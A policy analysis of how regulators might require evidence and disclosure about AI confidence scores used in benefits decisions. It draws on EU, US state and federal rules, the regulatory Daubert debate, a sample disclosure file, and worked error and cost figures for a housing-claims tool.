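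Under Article 86, a person subject to a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A claimant could learn that a low score had led to a refusal, but the article does not entitle them to know the score's error rate.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems that public authorities already use can have until August 2030 to comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear whether a claimant can rely on it sooner.

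### US state laws on automated decisions

In 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to document a system's intended uses and known limitations for their customers. People who receive an adverse decision in areas such as jobs, housing or lending will be entitled to an explanation and human review. The new law drops the earlier requirement for impact assessments, so it relies mostly on disclosure.

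From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to notify people beforehand and explain on request how the technology reached its result. Neither state requires a business to publish how often its confidence scores are wrong.

### Who has to produce the evidence

| Rule | Who produces it | Who sees it | If it is missing |
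|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 512 | The lawyer using the tool | Usually only the law firm | Possible discipline under state rules |
| New York's model rule | Whoever signs the paper | The court sees a signature | Possible sanctions |
| Lead-only rules for face matches | The police, who need other evidence | A judge, and often the defence | The arrest may be unlawful |
| M-25-21 | The agency | Its own reviewer; the public sees an inventory | The agency must stop or obtain a waiver |
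| Canada's directive | The department and outside experts | The public sees at least a summary | Measures within the government |
| EU Articles 13 to 15 | The supplier | Users get the instructions; regulators can demand more | Fines or removal from the market |
| EU Article 86 | The organisation that made the decision | The person affected | A complaint to a regulator |
| Colorado and California, from 2027 | Developers and businesses | Customers and people affected | Action by state authorities |

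Whether a benefits office must produce evidence about its confidence scores depends on who runs it. Unemployment insurance in the United States is run mostly by the states, which M-25-21 does not bind. A claimant about to lose benefits can still usually get a hearing under constitutional due process rules. At the hearing, the claimant can ask what "not eligible, 92%" means, but the office may never have tested the score and may be unable to answer.

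## Deciding what evidence and disclosure to require

A regulator could require the office to test its score before any claimant has to ask about it. The Daubert factors are a reasonable guide to what the test should cover, although they were written for judges, whose job differs from a regulator's.

A judge rules on one piece of evidence in one case and can exclude it if it is too weak. The opposing side is present and has every reason to look for flaws. A regulator, by contrast, sets terms for thousands of decisions, usually before the people affected know the tool exists, so nobody has the job of arguing against the score. The regulator therefore needs a substitute for the opposing side, such as an outside tester.

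A regulator also has more choices than a judge. It can allow a score for renewals but not for new claims, or allow it for three months and stop its use if a sample of the answers turns out badly. These choices matter because one wrong approval could affect every claimant in a state.

### The "regulatory Daubert" debate

Twenty years ago, American lawyers argued about a similar extension of courtroom standards for scientific evidence to federal agencies. Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, proposed that judges apply Daubert principles when reviewing the science behind an agency's rules. Agencies would have to disclose their assumptions, policy choices and uncertainties. Judges would check the agencies' methods but would not choose the policy or do their own statistics.

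One of Raul and Dwyer's examples is a 2000 case about chloroform in drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a goal of zero, although its own evidence supported a higher level, and the court struck the goal down. But the statute specifically required the best available science, and the EPA had told the court that it no longer wanted to defend its decision. These two facts, which Raul and Dwyer acknowledge, make the case weak evidence for a general rule.

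They also argue that closer review can protect an agency. Another court rejected a limit on salmonella in meat partly because of a few equivocal statements in the rule's text. A judge who had examined all the evidence might have upheld the limit.

*Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act* (Wagner, 2004) examines a law that lets anyone ask a federal agency to correct or withdraw information it has published. Makers and users of the weedkiller atrazine petitioned the EPA under this law to disregard studies of atrazine's effects on hormones, because the agency had not yet approved a test for such effects. Whether to act before an official test exists is a policy choice, but the petitioners presented it as a question of scientific quality. An AI vendor could make the same argument against an outsider who finds that its confidence scores are too high, since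 there is no official test for those either.

Wagner also objected that these challenges favour whoever can pay for them. Companies or their representatives had filed about two thirds of the petitions against the EPA, although environmental groups had filed half of those against two other agencies. In one court case, the losing side had to pay $87,887 for a Daubert hearing, a sum few benefits claimants could risk.

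The law also exempted much of the research that companies submit to get a licence, even though studies have found that sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor. A rule on confidence scores should instead require that the vendor's own tests be examined first.

Courts have not adopted the proposal. A 2017 Oklahoma Bar Association article quoted the observation that no court had yet required an agency to exclude expert testimony under Daubert. Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, accepts that the test has improved expert evidence in court but sees little reason to think judges handle science better than agencies do. For a regulator of AI scores, the most useful part of the proposal is the duty to disclose assumptions and uncertainties, which does not depend on a judge.

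### The gold standard science order

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, required federal agencies to follow nine principles that overlap with the Daubert factors. Science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, designed so that evidence could refute its hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. The list omits general acceptance, which is one of the Daubert factors.

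Staff who use scientific information in a decision must document its uncertainties, including how they carry through any model. The order defines scientific information to include statistical models and analyses, so it arguably covers a confidence score that a federal agency relies on. Guidance from the White House science office (OSTP, 2025) defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis by several methods and get consistent results. A vendor that reran its own test with the same settings would not meet that definition.

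The order is weaker on public disclosure. Agencies must publish data and models only for information with a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private-sector decisions. They do not have to disclose risk models used to guide enforcement or select its targets, so a score used to pick claimants for fraud investigation could stay secret. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

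Most criticism of the "gold standard science" order concerns who decides whether someone has broken the rules. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee to run that process and correct scientific information, following Information Quality Act procedures. Thousands of people signed an open letter against the order (Tollefson and Garisto, 2025, *Trump's call for 'gold standard science' prompts outcry*). Wagner and David Michaels argued in *Science* that appointees could use vague definitions to override agency scientists (summarised in EHN, *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*).

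The *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* from Rep. Tonko's office objects that the order could let political staff investigate scientists, discipline them and "correct" their work. The order is somewhat narrower on discipline, because the appointee refers possible violations to human resources officials. The power to correct the science is a more serious problem, because an appointee who wanted to keep or drop a benefits tool could find fault with any test that supported the opposite decision.

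The order also has supporters. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis calls it "a sea-change in national policy". The institute had used the Information Quality Act in 2003 to ask agencies to withdraw climate models. EPA (2026) has committed to the order's principles in a report on how it is carrying them out.

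The principles are mostly sensible, and a regulator could use them for confidence scores if it appointed someone with no stake in the result to judge each test.

### Three objections to using the factors

A regulator can use costs to calculate a maximum error rate, which the Daubert factors do not specify. Suppose an officer whose time costs $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to decide a claim, so letting the tool decide saves $10. If a wrong decision does $2,000 of harm, that saving justifies an error rate at most 10/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points, above the officers' rate. If officers get 5% of such claims wrong, the tool's limit would be 5.5%. If a wrong decision did $50 of harm, the limit would be 25%.

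Nobody can put an exact figure on the harm of losing a home, and people will choose different figures, but stating the chosen figure at least lets them argue about it.

Perrier's measure of what a company can be said to know also has a threshold that varies with the stakes, but it multiplies accuracy by a factor for speed. With a reference time of 15 minutes, an officer who takes that long and is right 95% of the time scores 0.475, while an instant tool that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. This may suit Perrier's question of what a company could easily have found out, but a regulator should set the error limit separately from speed.

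Another objection is that judges have applied such tests unevenly. Raul and Dwyer describe courts' review of agency science as "extremely uneven", even among judges of the same court. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, points to judges' weak training in mathematics and science and proposes peer review to help them. Judges also disagree about how to treat evidence that is persuasive only in combination. In a case about whether the drug Parlodel caused strokes, the trial judge excluded experts who had drawn on several kinds of study, and critics argued that weighing those studies was the jury's job.

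Wagner noted in 2004 that there was little systematic research on how often judges get Daubert rulings wrong. A regulator can avoid some errors of this kind by employing statisticians and giving every vendor the same written test. If the test is badly designed, though, the regulator will make the same mistake about every product.

Wagner (2005) adds that interested parties are poor judges of scientific quality and that the scientific community's collective judgement is a better guide. This is a reason to let claimants' lawyers and vendors submit evidence about a confidence score but leave the assessment to independent experts.

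Requiring strict proof could also keep out tools that make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose officers get 15% of 30,000 claims a year wrong and a tool would get 10% wrong. Each year of delay then means 1,500 more wrong decisions, and a rule requiring an error rate below 1% would keep the tool out indefinitely.

The answer is to compare the tool with the officers on the same claims. If each decided 600 claims with those results, the difference of 5 percentage points would have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points, which is good evidence that the tool is better. The vendor or the office should have to produce this comparison because, as Wagner says of toxic products, a rule that leaves the proof to the injured person rewards a company for not investigating.

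A tool can repeat one mistake in every similar file, so the comparison should include the size of the largest group of related mistakes as well as the total number of mistakes.

### Four ways to regulate a score

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | It is cheap and does not delay useful tools | Somebody has to read the file and be able to refuse the tool |
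| Approval before use | An independent body checks the evidence before anyone is harmed | It is slow, and each approval covers one version |
| Requirements that rise with the stakes | The most testing goes to the most harmful mistakes | An office may understate the stakes |
| A ban on using the score to settle a case | It limits the damage from an untested score | It may also block a tool that is better than the officers |

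Disclosure works best when the reader has a choice, such as a hospital that can buy another product if it sees a poor error rate. A claimant cannot take the claim to another benefits office, so disclosure by public agencies is probably too weak unless a court, auditor or regulator can act on what is disclosed.

Approval before use works badly if a vendor updates its model every month and a review takes three months, although change plans like the FDA's reduce this problem. The regulator also needs enough skilled staff, or the approval queue will delay good tools along with bad ones.

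Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova distinguish medical systems, which need high accuracy across different groups of people, from leisure applications, which do not. Requirements that rise with the stakes fit this distinction, but they can fail if the person assessing the stakes misjudges them. Instead of relying on the office's own questionnaire, a regulator could list high-stakes outcomes in the rule, such as any refusal, reduction or recovery of benefits.

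A ban on deciding a case by its confidence score is the easiest option to announce, but it may be the hardest to enforce because an officer who glances at the tool's answer and approves it has complied on paper. The ban would have more effect if the officer also had to record evidence for the decision other than the score, such as a payslip or a call to the employer.

These options work better together. An office could publish a disclosure file for every score, get an outside test where mistakes could do serious harm, and let only officers make refusals until the score has passed that test.

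### A disclosure file

The file below uses the results of the benefits tool's test on 1,000 claims. It is short enough for a manager to read before signing a contract.

| Item | Entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | When version 4.2 gives an answer about a new housing claim a score of 0.9 or above, the answer is right at least 87% of the time |
| Version | Model, prompt, source documents, numerical precision and threshold, with dates |
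| Test population | 1,000 closed housing claims, with the right answers established by officers who did not see the scores |
| Errors by score | 60 of 600 at 0.9 or above; 75 of 250 from 0.7 to 0.9; 90 of 150 below 0.7 |
| Errors by group, at 0.9 or above | 25 of 100 with translated documents; 35 of 500 others |
| Errors by direction | Wrong refusals and wrong awards not yet counted |
| Abstentions | 400 of 1,000 passed to officers; number of valid claims among them not yet counted |
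| Reviewers | Who ran the test, who paid, and whether the vendor could change or block the results |
| Limits | The test did not include emergency claims or check for missed exemptions |
| Retest triggers | A change to the model, prompt, documents or housing law; 30 or more errors in a quarterly sample of 200 |

The claim uses 87% instead of the observed 90% because the true error rate could be as high as 12.7%. That figure would still mislead someone with translated documents, so the file must also include the errors by group.

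Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova point out that overall accuracy does not show what kind of errors a system makes or how serious they are, which is why the file separates wrong refusals from wrong awards. They also suggest analysing low-scoring outputs to find the sources of error. An office could do this with the 400 abstentions and might discover, for example, that most of those cases are missing the same form.

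The entry on reviewers follows a reform that Wagner proposed for both courts and agencies. Researchers would disclose who funded their work and any contract that let the sponsor suppress bad results or rewrite the report.

The file should show its gaps. "Not yet counted" tells a buyer what to ask for, while a missing row may go unnoticed.

The regulator should receive the whole file, the individual test results and a record of every change to the system. It should also keep some labelled claims that the vendor has never seen, so it can repeat the test. It may need confidential material, such as the code that turns the model's output into a score.

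The office's managers need the same file without the vendor's secrets. The officers need much less, and could be shown a line on the screen that reads "Of 100 answers like this, 90 were right", or 75 for a claim with translated documents, followed by the most important limits. If the office hides the score from officers, it should still tell them which kinds of claim the tool handles badly.

In its notice, the office should tell the claimant that it used an AI tool, what answer and score the tool gave in this case, which facts the tool relied on, and how often such answers are wrong for similar claims. It should also explain how to correct a fact and get a decision from an officer. The office could keep details of a fraud score from the public, but anyone it accuses of fraud needs to know enough to respond.

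### Deciding on 50,000 claims a year

If the office receives 50,000 housing claims a year like those in the test, the tool would score 60% of them, or 30,000, at 0.9 or above. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,000 of those answers would be wrong, with a range of 2,340 to 3,810. Officers would decide the other 20,000 claims in any case, so the choice affects only the 30,000 that score 0.9 or above.

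The office could let the tool decide claims, or not use it at all. It could also use the score to choose which claims to review. Officers would decide every claim before seeing the tool's answer, and a colleague would review any high-scoring claim on which the officer and the tool disagreed. Deciding first keeps the tool's answer from influencing the officers.

The results depend on how often officers are wrong, which the office has not measured, and on whether officers and the tool make mistakes on the same claims. The table shows the number of wrong decisions among the 30,000 claims, assuming the second look is right 80% of the time.

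| Officers' error rate | No tool | Tool decides | Queue, if mistakes are unrelated | Queue, if mistakes overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 3,000 | 990 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,380 | 3,000 |
| 15% | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,770 | 3,300 |

If officers are wrong on 10% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the two will disagree on 18% of the claims, or 5,400. In another 300 cases both are wrong, so they agree and nobody notices the error. After the second look, 1,080 of the 5,400 are still wrong, for a total of 1,380 errors. If officers and the tool are wrong on exactly the same claims, they never disagree, so none of the errors reach the queue.

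On these figures, the office should choose the queue. If officers are wrong 5% or 10% of the time, the queue produces fewer than half as many mistakes as letting the tool decide. At worst, it produces 300 more mistakes than the better of the other two options. Letting the tool decide would add 1,500 wrong decisions a year if officers turned out to be wrong only 5% of the time.

The queue adds up to 1,650 hours a year to officers' work, at 15 minutes for each second look. Letting the tool decide would free 7,500 hours, worth $300,000 at $40 an hour. If officers are wrong 5% of the time, the office would save $200 for each extra wrong decision, which is a poor bargain if a wrong decision does $2,000 of harm. But officers could use the freed time to spend another 22 minutes on each of the 20,000 harder claims, and the office does not know how many mistakes that would prevent.

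The officers' error rate is the missing fact most likely to change the choice. The office could measure it by giving ordinary officers the 600 high-scoring test claims, with the usual 15 minutes for each, and could then check how far their mistakes overlap with the tool's. If officers got 90 of the 600 wrong, including most of the 60 that the tool got wrong, the queue would have little advantage over letting the tool decide, and the tool would save a great deal of time.

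Even then, the office should treat claims with translated documents separately. About 5,000 of the 30,000 claims would have them, and the tool would get 1,250 of those wrong. Officers should keep deciding these claims themselves unless their own error rate is close to 25%.

The choice could also depend on whether the tool's mistakes are mostly wrong refusals or wrong awards. If 45 of its 60 wrong answers in the test were refusals, letting it decide would mean wrongly refusing about 2,250 people a year. The office could instead let the tool make awards and send every refusal to an officer, which would leave about 750 wrong awards a year.
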